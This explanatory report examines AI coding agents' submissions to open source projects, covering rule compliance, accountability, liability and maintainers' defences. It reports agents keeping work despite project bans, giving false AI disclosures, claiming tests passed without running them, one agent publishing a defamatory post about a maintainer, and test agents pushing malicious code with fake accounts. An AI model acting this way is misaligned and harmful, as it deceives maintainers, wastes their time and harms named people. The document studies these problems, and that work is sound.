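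|---|---|---|---|
| Do not contribute AI work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose AI use | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | no estimate | 0–33% |

Most agents will add a disclosure or run a test when prompted, but they rarely withdraw a finished contribution. When a message quoted the project's ban and asked them to withdraw, GPT-5.5 kept its work in all 30 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most compliant, withdrew in 7 of 30.

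Yang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more stubborn, but their evidence is weak. GPT-5.5 withdrew in none of its 30 cases and the older GPT-5.3-Codex in two, a difference that could easily be chance. The figures for steps reserved for a person rest on only nine or ten runs per agent. All four models date from July 2026 or earlier, so later ones may behave differently.

The test of the ban is also a little harsh, because the agents worked in a closed copy of the project and never sent anything to its maintainers. A user may want to fix a bug for private use even if the project would reject the patch, and an agent could reasonably help. It should still tell the user about the ban, which the tested agents did not do.

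Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI was involved. A maintainer who only checks that the form is complete would accept these disclosures. Yang and colleagues point out that the software running an agent already has the model's name and could add it to the disclosure automatically.

Dang and colleagues also tried giving agents the rules in a single file. This raised compliance by about nine percentage points, but the agents still broke more than a third of the rules that applied. Some of these apparent violations may be errors in the checking programs, since human reviewers rejected about one in eight of the programs they sampled. There is no comparable figure for people, who also ignore contribution guides.

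Real projects show a similar gap. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,541 agent commits in 268 repositories with the instructions in those repositories' agent files. The agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. If they had only overlooked an occasional line, most instructions would have had middling compliance rates. Compliance varied with the kind of instruction and the agent, so maintainers may get further by rewriting the instructions that agents never follow than by adding reminders.

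### Operators who overrule the project

None of these experiments measures how often an operator reads a rule and has the agent break it. The test of the ban comes closest, because the user wanted a fix and the project did not want AI contributions. The agents did what the user wanted. But the user never mentioned the ban, so the test shows how agents behave when nobody draws their attention to the conflict.

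An agent has good reason to put its operator ahead of a project's rules. Anyone, including an attacker, can write instructions into a public repository, and an agent that obeyed all of them would be dangerous to use. If a project bans AI contributions, the agent could report the ban to its operator and let the operator decide. The operator could then no longer claim ignorance, which matters in deciding who is responsible for the submission.

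Without such a report, a maintainer cannot tell a deceptive operator from a careless one, because both send the same pull request with the same box ticked. The agent's session log would often show which it was, and Baltes and colleagues want tools to attach these logs to pull requests automatically. But a log would not cover code that someone pasted from a chatbot in a browser, and an operator with something to hide would try not to attach it.

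### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom identified eight features that the rules of lasting commons tend to share, and Baltes and colleagues turn each one into advice for software projects. Agents complicate all eight, especially boundaries, monitoring and sanctions.

Clear boundaries let everyone tell who may use a commons. Some projects base theirs on who is contributing. Ghostty exempts its maintainers from the AI rules that outsiders must follow, and ESLint is one of six projects in Robles and German's sample that limit contributions to work maintainers have already accepted. Rules based on identity are weak when an agent can use anyone's account and new accounts are free. Baltes and colleagues would instead set requirements for the contribution, with all contributors stating which parts they checked by hand and how they tested the change, whether or not they report using AI. Maintainers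 then wouldn't have to guess who is human, but an agent can make these statements too. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, some agents wrote that all tests had passed without running the relevant ones.

Ostrom's second principle is that rules should suit local conditions, and software projects follow it thoroughly. DuckDB, a database, distinguishes bug fixes, which have a checkable right answer, from new features, which require judgement about design. Of the 823 rules in Dang and colleagues' study, only 12 had similar rules in other projects, and some rules contradict each other. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message and Flask forbids one. A regular contributor learns a project's rules once, but an agent that visits twenty projects has to look up the rules for each, and agents seldom do. A common disclosure format would be easier to follow, though projects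 would lose some freedom to set their own.

In commons that last, the people who live under the rules can usually help change them. Open source has a strong tradition of this. After a member of the Node.js steering committee submitted 19,000 lines generated with Claude Code, more than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. But someone who has an agent send a single patch has little reason to join a debate about the rules or to feel bound by its outcome.

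Monitoring is harder because a maintainer cannot see who or what prepared a change. In 117 of the flagged cases, the only reason maintainers gave was that the work looked like AI. A bot at Transformers watches for other signs, flagging new accounts and people who copy an unusual number of repositories within 24 hours, but it will also flag some eager beginners. Baltes and colleagues suggest checking the evidence instead. A tool could run the contributor's new test on the old code, where it should fail, because a test that passes with the bug still present can't show that the change fixed it. Checks like this also save reviewers' time.

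Ostrom found that penalties usually began small and grew with repeated or serious offences. Written AI policies mostly skip the small penalties. Of the 188 countermeasures that Hora and colleagues found, 91 were closing the pull request with little or no review and 39 were banning the user. Vitest, a testing tool, has a milder procedure. Its maintainers label a suspected agent's submission "maybe automated" and close it after three days unless a real person responds. Ghostty adds offenders to a public list that other projects can use.

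Such steps work only on people who come back under the same name. If D is the chance that a careless submission leads to a ban, k the cost of replacing the account and g what the submitter expects to gain, a ban deters only when

Dk > g

For a long-standing contributor, k includes years of reputation, but for a new account it is close to zero, so banning new accounts deters hardly anyone, however good the detection is. A project can instead make new accounts less useful. Jaeger, a tool for tracing software faults, limits how many pull requests a new contributor may have open, so in effect every newcomer starts with the first penalty. llama.cpp, a program for running AI models, has a policy that includes an instruction for autonomous agents to remove the project from their list of targets. This works only if the agent opens the policy file and obeys it.

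People also need a quick and easy way to settle disputes. Baltes and colleagues propose that a reviewer who doubts a change can ask the contributor to walk through it, and that a designated maintainer hears complaints. Disputes take up a lot of reviewers' time when contributors can generate replies without effort. A maintainer of typescript-eslint, a code-checking tool, described such reviews as "effectively babysitting someone's Claude instance". Many projects therefore reject suspected slop without discussion, which saves time but leaves wrongly accused contributors no way to appeal. Contributors objected in only 4.1% of the flagged cases, though some who disagreed may have left without objecting.

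Outside authorities should respect a community's right to make its own rules. For most projects, the main outside authority is GitHub, which controls the available settings and also sells an AI coding tool. Since 2026 it has let projects turn off pull requests. Zig had already moved to a competitor, Codeberg, and expected fewer rule violations there because GitHub had heavily promoted AI-assisted submissions. Raskin and colleagues note that Codeberg has since banned AI-generated contributions in its terms of service. However, a project that changes hosts cannot change an agent's default behaviour, which its maker sets.

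Ostrom's last principle is that large commons need several layers of rules. An agent that sends one pull request to each of fifty projects looks harmless to each project, and only the platform can see all fifty pull requests. Baltes and colleagues want software foundations to collect figures on review work across projects, though many foundations depend on donations. The companies that build agents form another layer. Yang and colleagues ask them to train agents to treat "do not contribute here" as a successful outcome, since in their tests a written ban almost never stopped an agent. Until companies do this, enforcing a ban requires a check outside the agent, such as a bot that closes the pull request or a person who has to approve it.

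## Who is accountable for what an agent submits?

A rule that a person must approve each submission works only if maintainers can find that person when something goes wrong. In February 2026 an agent attacked a maintainer who had rejected its work, and for days nobody knew whose agent it was.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun sent the project a pull request with a small speed improvement. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he closed it under matplotlib's rule that a person who understands the change must vouch for it. The pull request also addressed an issue that the maintainers had reserved for newcomers. The agent then searched the web for information about Shambaugh and published a blog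 post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity, based partly on invented details. It later posted an apology and kept sending pull requests to other projects.

About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly from people who had followed a link straight to its blog. He could not find out who was running the agent. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own machines to keep an agent working with little supervision, so no company could simply switch it off.

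The Decoder reported that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, and said they responded to the criticism with a single instruction: "you should act more professional".

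The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", but contained no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of its lines had appeared.

None of this can be verified. Shambaugh gave a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. His best evidence is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, with the attack eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept that up, but an operator could have sent the agent one message at the right moment without leaving a trace in the activity record.

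The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down, and the account then became inactive. He had found clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. In his posts, he reports no other consequence for the operator, whose name never became public.

### An operator that investigated itself

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, faced a more serious case in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organisations without permission. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

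AISI had the agents' logs and stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem. It notified GitHub and the people affected, helped remove what the agent had left behind, and published its findings a week later. It also listed its own mistakes, including open internet access, the lack of live monitoring and some badly configured tasks, and said it would seek an outside review.

Few operators could do what AISI did. Its security team noticed the problem through unusual network traffic, but someone running an agent at home has no such team. The maintainer also depended on AISI's willingness to come forward, since the fake accounts would probably not have led anyone to a government institute.

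### Who could have prevented it?

A common principle in law and economics is to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the harm with the least effort and expense. For an agent's submissions, that could be the operator, the developer of the model, the maker of the agent software or the platform that hosts the project.

Operators choose the task and the accounts, stand to gain from the result, and can require the agent to ask before it publishes anything or turn it off altogether. A comment from MJ Rathbun's account, which Shambaugh quotes, disputed the operator's responsibility on the grounds that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions, though the powers above go further than that. A more persuasive defense is that this operator could not have foreseen the attack, since Shambaugh knew of no earlier case and the personality file was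 fairly tame. That might excuse the first post, but not leaving the agent running for six days afterwards. Later operators will find it harder to say they were surprised, because the case received so much publicity.

The model matters too. AISI gave seven models the same kind of task in 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so the difference between the models is less clear than it looks. Still, a developer can change how a model behaves for all its users at once, and can also search its own records. In a review of four other incidents, Anthropic had Claude check 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

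Such a search would have been less useful in the matplotlib case. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. Each may have received only ordinary requests to fix a bug or write a blog post. If someone runs a freely available model on their own computer, its developer has no records to search.

The maker of agent software decides what an agent may do by default. OpenClaw's standard personality file encouraged agents to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking, and it invited them to rewrite the file. OpenClaw's makers could have required approval by default for public posts about named people, but users can undo such a setting, and hundreds of thousands of computers already had copies of the software. Holding free software developers liable for its misuse would also add to the load on open source volunteers.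 Changing the default would burden them much less, and it would reach operators who never look at their settings, who probably also supervise their agents least.

GitHub and similar platforms can see what an account does across many projects and can suspend the account. They cannot easily tell whether a single pull request is worth a maintainer's time, and a mistaken suspension could shut a person out of much of open source. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that online services give agents a separate access route. A service could attract agents to that route with higher usage limits, and could close it in an emergency without shutting out people. An agent that uses its operator's ordinary login would still enter by the route meant for people.

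More than one of these parties can be responsible for the same submission. The operator can usually prevent wasted review time most easily, since a few minutes of testing can save a maintainer an hour. When agents run by thousands of operators share a habit, such as ignoring a project's ban on AI, model developers can more easily correct it in training.

### Account terms and sign-offs

Formally, GitHub already holds the operator responsible. Under its terms of service, a human must create every account and is responsible for anything that happens on it. Its terms for business customers define a "machine account" as one used only for automated tasks. A person must register the account with a valid email address, accept the terms on its behalf and take responsibility for its actions, even if several people direct it.

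But an email address may not reveal a name, and GitHub has no duty to pass it on to a maintainer. The terms are also a contract between GitHub and the account holder, so a maintainer can report a breach but generally can't enforce them.

Contributors to the Linux kernel must add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to every change. The line certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel does not accept anonymous contributions. Its guidance on AI coding assistants forbids agents to add this line, so a person must review the code, sign it off and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool and model version, which could help maintainers find related changes if a model turns out to make a particular kind of mistake.

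An agent running on its operator's computer can add the sign-off without the operator noticing, because Git, the program that records changes to the code, can fill in the line from the name stored in its settings. The certificate also covers the right to submit the code, not whether it works, so a contributor can truthfully sign a broken patch. Even so, a false sign-off gives the project a name to pursue, which Shambaugh never had. Some projects doubt that anyone can honestly sign for AI output. Of the 42 projects in Robles and German's sample that prohibit AI, 15 cite this certificate or a similar statement of authorship as a reason.

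Projects that rely on sign-off assume that a person decided to send the change. Robles and German call accountability "unassignable" when nobody directed the particular submission. They say projects can either require a human operator to accept accountability or refuse fully autonomous submissions. An operator who accepts accountability has to be able to explain the change, revise or withdraw it after review, and deal with problems it causes later.

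MJ Rathbun would have failed under either rule, since its operator had told it not to pass on questions. Other operators would probably respond differently to each rule. A ban on autonomous submissions gives them a reason to hide the agent, and it mainly catches those who don't bother to hide it. Accepting agents whose operators answer for them gives honest operators some reason to come forward, but maintainers then have to check that the answers come from a person. A small project may reasonably prefer the ban because it takes less work to apply.

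### Licence plates for agents

Several researchers want agents to carry identifiers that lead back to their operators. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system its own ID, containing a unique code and information such as past incidents or a link to the agent that created that copy. The IDs would be reliable only if people couldn't forge them, alter them in transit, or attach someone else's ID to their own agent. Digital signatures, which already protect websites, could prevent some of this.

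An ID of this kind identifies the agent but not necessarily a person. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues therefore adds "identity binding", which verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only for good reason, much as an internet provider may identify a customer in a criminal investigation.

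Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed version from a workshop in August 2026. An operator would register an agent with an independent registry and receive a pseudonymous identifier. Like a licence plate, the identifier would mean little to most people who saw it, but someone the agent had harmed could ask the registry to trace it. A project could ignore the identifier, check only that one exists, or ask for more information, such as what the operator had authorised the agent to do. The registry would disclose sensitive details only through a legal process. Hadfield and colleagues think the system could start without new legislation, using technical standards that already exist or are under development.

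With such a system, Shambaugh might have reached the operator within hours, and the operator could have stayed anonymous to everyone else. But the workshop's identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means each recipient sees a different one. This stops projects from tracking an operator across the internet, but it also means that fifty of them could receive poor patches from the same operator without knowing it. Only the registry could link those patches to one operator, so someone would have to give it the authority and money to do it.

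Agents that behave like people create a harder problem. If a project demands identifiers from agents only, careless operators can let their agents pass as human. If it demands identification from everyone, people who have never used an agent lose their anonymity. The 2025 paper warns that less anonymity can expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowing and suppress unusual ideas. Some open source contributors have good reasons to use a pseudonym, such as those who work on tools for evading censorship. A registry could keep their names private, but it could also leak them or have to hand them to a government.

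The 2024 paper recommends trying IDs where AI systems can have a large effect, such as in financial transactions or when they contact people. Under its proposal, services could restrict agents without an ID but not exclude them. A pull request carries much less risk than a bank transfer, but it takes up a person's attention. Chan and colleagues leave open how IDs would work for people who run AI systems themselves, as MJ Rathbun's operator did with the OpenClaw software, but they suggest a free, automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

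Identifying an agent does not show that its work is good. The 2025 paper cites a study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it, since the worse sites had more reason to want it. If maintainers treated registration as a sign of competence, operators of bad agents might be the first to register.

Records of what the operator approved may be as useful as an identifier. A log showing whether MJ Rathbun's operator saw the blog post before publication would have settled a question that Shambaugh could only answer with odds. Records become more important when several agents share a job. Anita Srinivasan (2026) points out on a law journal's blog that most discussion of liability assumes a single agent, though one agent may split a request among agents built by other companies. She wants lawmakers to require traceable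 records before courts have to improvise.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article, distinguishes "thin" identification, which links an AI system's action to a person or company, from "thick" identification, which also tells one AI system from another. Thick identification is difficult because agents can be copied or split. For a maintainer who has wasted time on a bad patch, thin identification would usually be enough.

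### What the law covers

An agent is not a legal person, so anyone who wants compensation has to claim against a human or an organisation. A law article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability on agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. It finds that all five doctrines fail because there is nobody to hold liable. It proposes a system modelled on the rules for ships, aircraft and driverless cars. Agents would need registration and financial backing, and authorities could suspend them.

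Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, draws on company law instead. Operators who registered their agents would get limited liability, and courts could remove that protection from operators who abused it. Proposals in Argentina and Delaware would create legal entities that agents run. Hadfield and colleagues warn that operators could use legal personhood to shift liability onto an agent. If the agent has no money, a maintainer who wins a lawsuit against it collects nothing.

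When the operator is known, existing law covers some kinds of harm fairly well. Defamation law may apply to false statements of fact, like the invented details about Shambaugh, although calling someone insecure is more likely to count as opinion. Computer crime laws may apply to malicious code, but they usually require intent, and an operator who never looked at the agent's work can deny having it. Financial losses are simpler to address because they have a definite amount. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI's Operator agent spent a user's money without authorisation.

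Wasted review time fits none of these categories. To succeed in negligence, a maintainer would have to show that the operator owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law recognises. English and American courts generally don't award negligence damages for financial loss unless it results from injury or property damage, and an unpaid maintainer may not have lost any wages. Maintainers who invite the public to send changes also accept that some will be bad. Reform proposals tend to focus on more serious harm. An article from LawAI proposes making it easier to establish a duty of care when an autonomous agent causes personal injury, while still asking courts to examine closely whether the harm was foreseeable.

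Product liability does not help much either. The European Union's new rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and cover injury, damaged property and destroyed data. They do not cover lost time, and they exempt free software supplied outside a business.

### Why nobody sues over a bad pull request

Even if the law did recognise wasted time as a loss, few maintainers would go to court over it. Let L be the maintainer's loss, q the chance of finding the operator and winning, and C the cost of bringing the claim. A claim is worth bringing only if

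qL > C

The figures from Click show how small L can be. Its 291 flagged pull requests came from 256 people, or about 1.1 each. Suppose each took an hour to handle at $100 an hour, a high estimate for most slop. Click's total loss would be $29,100, but the average claim against one contributor would be about $114. With an even chance of success, that claim is worth $57, which would hardly cover a lawyer's fee for writing a letter. The maintainers would also need a court order to get names from GitHub, and many contributors may live in other countries.

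A class action doesn't solve this, because it combines many people's claims against one defendant, whereas Click has one group of maintainers and 256 possible defendants who acted separately. A class action would be better suited to a case against one operator whose agent sent a bad pull request to each of 500 projects, because the losses would total $50,000. But without a shared identifier, none of the projects would know about the others.

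Lawmakers have dealt with small, scattered losses before by letting each victim claim a fixed sum. In the United States, people who receive certain illegal automated calls can claim $500 per call without proving their losses. A similar rule for agents would need a workable definition of an illegal pull request, and it would scare off beginners if it covered honest mistakes. A rule limited to dishonest conduct, such as falsely stating that a person has reviewed the code, would be easier to define. Maintainers would still have to identify the agent's operator.

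## Can projects protect themselves and stay open to newcomers?

Maintainers can rarely recover the hours they lose to a stranger's bad pull request, so they have to prevent the loss. The simplest way is to let fewer strangers contribute. But many maintainers started out as strangers to their projects, and a project that shuts newcomers out may later run short of people. A project's resilience, or ability to keep working through the flood, depends on whether maintainers can still review useful changes and whether newcomers still become maintainers.

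### Apache DataFusion in 2026

Apache DataFusion is a query engine, the part of a database system that processes requests for data. In March 2026, its written rules on AI seemed to be enough. Board minutes of the Apache Software Foundation (2026), the non-profit behind the project, include a report that the guidelines "seem to be working well" and that maintainers had seen fewer "AI Dumps".

By autumn the guidelines were no longer enough. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026), Andrew Lamb, one of the maintainers, reports that the project's open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. On 3 September one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and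 some had submitted over 500 altogether.

A small imbalance is enough to produce a backlog like this. DataFusion merged about nine changes a day in the spring, according to Lamb's June 2026 report to the foundation's board. If the backlog took six weeks to grow from 300 to 500 pull requests, it was growing by about five a day.

Lamb had always felt that anyone who had learned enough to write a patch deserved a review. He used to put newcomers first, because the project needed code and teaching them was an investment in the community. In October he reversed that order in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026). Long-standing contributors were waiting weeks for a review, and larger improvements to the engine were progressing slowly. He now prioritizes people who use the software, people who have contributed before, changes that another contributor has approved, and accounts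 more than a year old with a reasonable history elsewhere. He admits this creates a chicken-and-egg problem for newcomers but is confident that motivated ones "will find a way".

### What the new rules changed

DataFusion's clearest success was with its automated tests, which run on every pull request. They used to run on computers that many Apache projects share, and on some days in the autumn they waited more than seven hours to start. The maintainers moved most of the tests to each contributor's own copy of the project, where they count against the contributor's GitHub allowance, and the wait fell to minutes.

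This change puts the burden back on the person who caused it without requiring a maintainer to judge anyone. A newcomer only has to switch on the tests in their copy and keep that copy up to date. According to Apache DataFusion's *Contributor guide*, the project still runs the full set of tests before merging a patch, so a contributor can't get a broken one merged by tampering with their own results.

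The other changes were meant to save reviewers' attention, and Lamb gives no measurements for them. Contributors without write access may have only three pull requests open at once, not counting drafts. Under the AI policy, agents should now open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight. A script labels "prolific authors" who probably put little effort into each submission, and maintainers close their pull requests sooner if the authors ignore review comments or paste in an agent's replies.

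Lamb also sends more work back before it is merged. One author had to read an agent's comments and rewrite them in their own words, and the patch then shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another change went from more than 1,200 lines to 191. These examples are hand-picked, and each took several rounds of review, but they suggest that some AI-assisted submissions are worth fixing.

On 1 December the number of open pull requests was still climbing, and Lamb did not expect that to change. A cap cannot stop it while the number of contributors grows. If A people without write access each have up to k pull requests open, the queue can hold

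Q = kA

With k = 3, only 167 people are needed to keep 500 pull requests open.

A long queue doesn't necessarily mean the rules have failed, though. A maintainer who ignores 400 hopeless pull requests and promptly reviews 100 good ones is doing well. A better measure would be how long a useful change waits for its first review, but Lamb does not report whether that time has fallen since the rules changed.

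### GitHub's limits

DataFusion's cap uses one of several controls that GitHub introduced in 2026. In February, GitHub let projects turn off pull requests or restrict them to collaborators, though it acknowledged in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* that "walls don't build communities". It added the cap on 17 June, and according to its announcement, projects can exempt people they trust without giving them write access. In August, GitHub extended the cap to all the repositories an organisation owns (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Chiang (2026) reports in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that by November projects could also restrict who opens issues.

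GitHub's evidence that the cap works is testimonials. In *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, a maintainer of AutoGPT writes that the cap "helped us want to review pull requests again", and maintainers of OpenClaw and the package manager Homebrew also praise it. GitHub chose these comments to promote its own product and published no before-and-after counts. But if dread of the review queue drives volunteers away, making them more willing to review is a real benefit.

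There is little independent evidence about limits on open pull requests. The GRASS project, which makes mapping software, set its limit at 20 per user as a precaution against a "storm" from a single account, according to Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*. No such storm had occurred, so GRASS's experience doesn't show whether the limit works.

In data from Raskin and colleagues, maintainers flagged about as many pull requests from July, the first full month with the cap available, as from June. This is only a rough check of the cap's effect, since many affected projects may not have switched it on, and the count might have risen further without it.

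The cap could not have done much against this kind of slop, because most of the people behind it submit only once. At Click, even limiting each person to one pull request ever would have removed only 35 of the 291 flagged submissions, or 12%. GitHub's cap is looser, because closing a pull request frees the slot for another. It therefore helps least in projects that close slop within hours, as many do.

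The cap is better suited to people like the one who sent DataFusion 12 pull requests in less than three hours. A limit of three would have forced that person to choose three, wait, or file the rest as drafts. GitHub is also exploring limits across repositories, to catch accounts that spread pull requests over hundreds of projects.

### The defences that practitioners prefer

Afroz and colleagues studied defences beyond GitHub's settings. They interviewed 11 maintainers, identified 11 defences from their answers, and judged how much effort each would take. They then asked 229 people who work on open source how likely they were to adopt each one.

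| Defence | Effort | Likely or very likely to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated checks | Low | 73% |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs, without review | Low | 71% |
| Asking contributors to show that they understand the change | Medium | 67% |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Asking for a plan or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fitting the AI policy to the project's mission | Medium | 60% |
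| Flagging risky submissions by signs such as account age | Medium | 58% |
| AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judging the contributor's intent before the code | High | 43% |
| Verified identity or a trusted member's endorsement | High | 39% |
| Sharing out the sorting of submissions among more people | High | 34% |

On average, 69% of respondents support the low-effort defences, 62% the medium-effort ones and 41% the high-effort ones. Overloaded people prefer defences that don't create more work. The survey measured which defences respondents would be willing to try, not whether those defences work, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer.

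AI reviewers divided respondents most sharply, with 39% unlikely to adopt them. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared maintainers whose projects had adopted GitHub Copilot's reviewer with maintainers whose projects had not yet done so. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each. People also submitted about 8% more pull requests and bots about 5% more, so the tool may have attracted contributions as well as helping to check them. The study did not measure hours, and maintainers might have spent less time on each comment. But adopting an AI reviewer may not shorten a project's queue.

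Sharing the work of sorting contributions is the least popular defence because a busy project may not have enough people to do it. It is also one of the few defences on the list that could train new reviewers. DataFusion encourages contributors who are waiting for a review to look at other people's pull requests, which teaches them the code and may help the person ahead of them in the queue.

### The rigidity trap

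Afroz and colleagues warn that the popular defences may lead projects into a "rigidity trap". A project under pressure closes some of the ways for outsiders to take part. This relieves its reviewers at once, so the decision looks right. Newcomers take a long time to become maintainers, so the damage appears only later, and the project may seem stable while its supply of future maintainers shrinks.

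The delay can be put in a simple equation. Let M(t) be the number of maintainers in year t, d the share who leave each year, L the number of years it takes a newcomer to become a maintainer, and A(t − L) the number of people who arrived L years earlier and are now ready for the role. Then

M(t+1) = (1 − d)M(t) + A(t − L)

Suppose a project has 20 maintainers, loses 10% of them each year, and replaces them with two people who began contributing three years earlier. If it shuts out newcomers today, it will still have 20 maintainers in three years, because earlier newcomers will still be becoming maintainers. Anyone who judges the decision during that time will see only its benefits. After that, the project loses 10% a year without replacement, and by the eighth year it has about 12 maintainers.

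The numbers are invented, and the trap is a prediction. Afroz and colleagues did not follow any newcomers to see whether they became maintainers. The fall in the merge rate for one-time contributors in 2025 could mean that beginners are losing a route into projects, or that maintainers are correctly rejecting people who never intended to stay.

The popular defences also differ in how much they shut people out. Automated checks reject a beginner's failing patch, but the beginner can see why it failed, fix it and try again. A beginner learns much less when a project closes a submission unread because it changes too many files. Beginners who don't know the project's habits are also more likely than regular contributors to trigger such a rule.

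Afroz and colleagues compare closing a project to protecting a website from an attack by unplugging the server. They prefer a small test that real newcomers pass easily, which they call "proof of engagement". A project might ask contributors why their change is needed, how it works and what alternatives they rejected. An agent can write plausible answers, but Afroz and colleagues think faking understanding is harder throughout a discussion and several revisions. They don't know how soon agents will learn to do it. The test also takes reviewers' time, but less than reading a large patch that nobody understands.

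The Godot game engine has chosen a different partial barrier. Godot (2026) announced that people with three or fewer merged pull requests need permission before they propose a new feature or a major restructuring. They can still fix bugs and write documentation, which helps them learn the code and lets maintainers get to know them. Godot also bans autonomous agents and most AI-written code. Its maintainers say it is much harder to justify spending free time on reviews if the feedback goes to a machine instead of a possible future maintainer.

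Rules like Godot's and Lamb's favor people with a record of good work. That helps keep out careless contributors, but a patient attacker can build a record too. Chiang points out that the backdoor in xz, a compression tool, and the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through software packages, both came from trusted developer accounts. Restricting outsiders reduces submissions, but a project still needs enough reviewers to check its insiders' work.

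### Ideas from outsiders, code from the project's agents

Some maintainers think pull requests from strangers are no longer useful. If an agent can write the code, an outsider's most useful contribution may be a clear description of a bug or missing feature, which the maintainers can have their own agents work on. Maintainers know how their own agents are set up and what they tend to get wrong, but they can't know this about a stranger's agents.

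*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests in late June 2026. Vercel set up a "software factory" in which one agent reproduces a bug, another fixes it and a third reviews the fix before a person decides whether to merge it. Four weeks later, according to Vercel, the factory was writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests the project merged and closing 70% to 80% of its issues. People and other agents must still have written most of the merged changes, so the project is only part of the way to replacing outside code. Some issues may also have been closed without the problem being solved, and four weeks is too short to know whether the fixes will last.

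Astro, a popular tool for building websites, uses agents in a similar way. The agents reproduce a bug and ask the person who reported it to confirm that the proposed fix works before a maintainer looks at it. Fred Schott, who created Astro, told MacManus that for five years issues had come in faster than the team could handle them, and that it can now deal with them as a weekly list of priorities.

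Schott's newer project, Flue, goes further and automatically closes every outside pull request. Bug fixes become issues, and feature proposals become discussions, so maintainers keep the ideas without having to review the code. The drawing tool tldraw also refuses outside pull requests.

Robles and German (2026) call this arrangement "stewardship" in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*. A small group controls who may write code, while everyone else can report problems and discuss what the software should do. They found five examples among the projects whose AI policies they had studied. OpenAI's Codex accepts outside code only by invitation. Ladybird, a web browser, accepts no public pull requests but welcomes bug reports and testing. Swamp and Symfony Language Tools also leave the code to their own teams and agents. Ghostty lets newcomers submit code once a maintainer has vouched for them.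 These projects restrict outside code because reviewing someone else's change can now take more effort than having an agent make it. All five use AI extensively, so the restrictions don't come from a dislike of AI-written code.

The earlier illustrative model shows when this reasoning holds. There, reviewing a newcomer's patch was worthwhile if pV + sW > r, meaning that the likely value of the change (pV) and of a lasting contributor (sW) together exceeded the cost of the review (r). Suppose a maintainer can get the same change from an agent with a hours of work. Merging the outsider's version then saves only those a hours, so the review is worthwhile if

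pa + sW > r

With the earlier values of p = 0.05, V = 10, W = 100 and r = 1, and with a equal to half an hour, the left side is about 2 if one newcomer in 50 stays, so the review is still easily worth an hour. If the number of newcomers triples and none of the extra ones stay, s, the chance that a newcomer stays, falls to one in 150. The left side then drops to about 0.7, and the review is no longer worthwhile. Without its own agents, the project would still gain about 1.2 hours' worth from the same review. In this example, closing the project to newcomers is justified only when it faces the flood and also has its own agents.

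The result depends heavily on s, which a project can raise by choosing more carefully whom to review. If a short conversation could pick out the newcomers most likely to stay, reviewing their patches would be worthwhile again. Godot's rule and Ghostty's vouching both try to identify such newcomers, while a project that closes completely loses the chance to find them.

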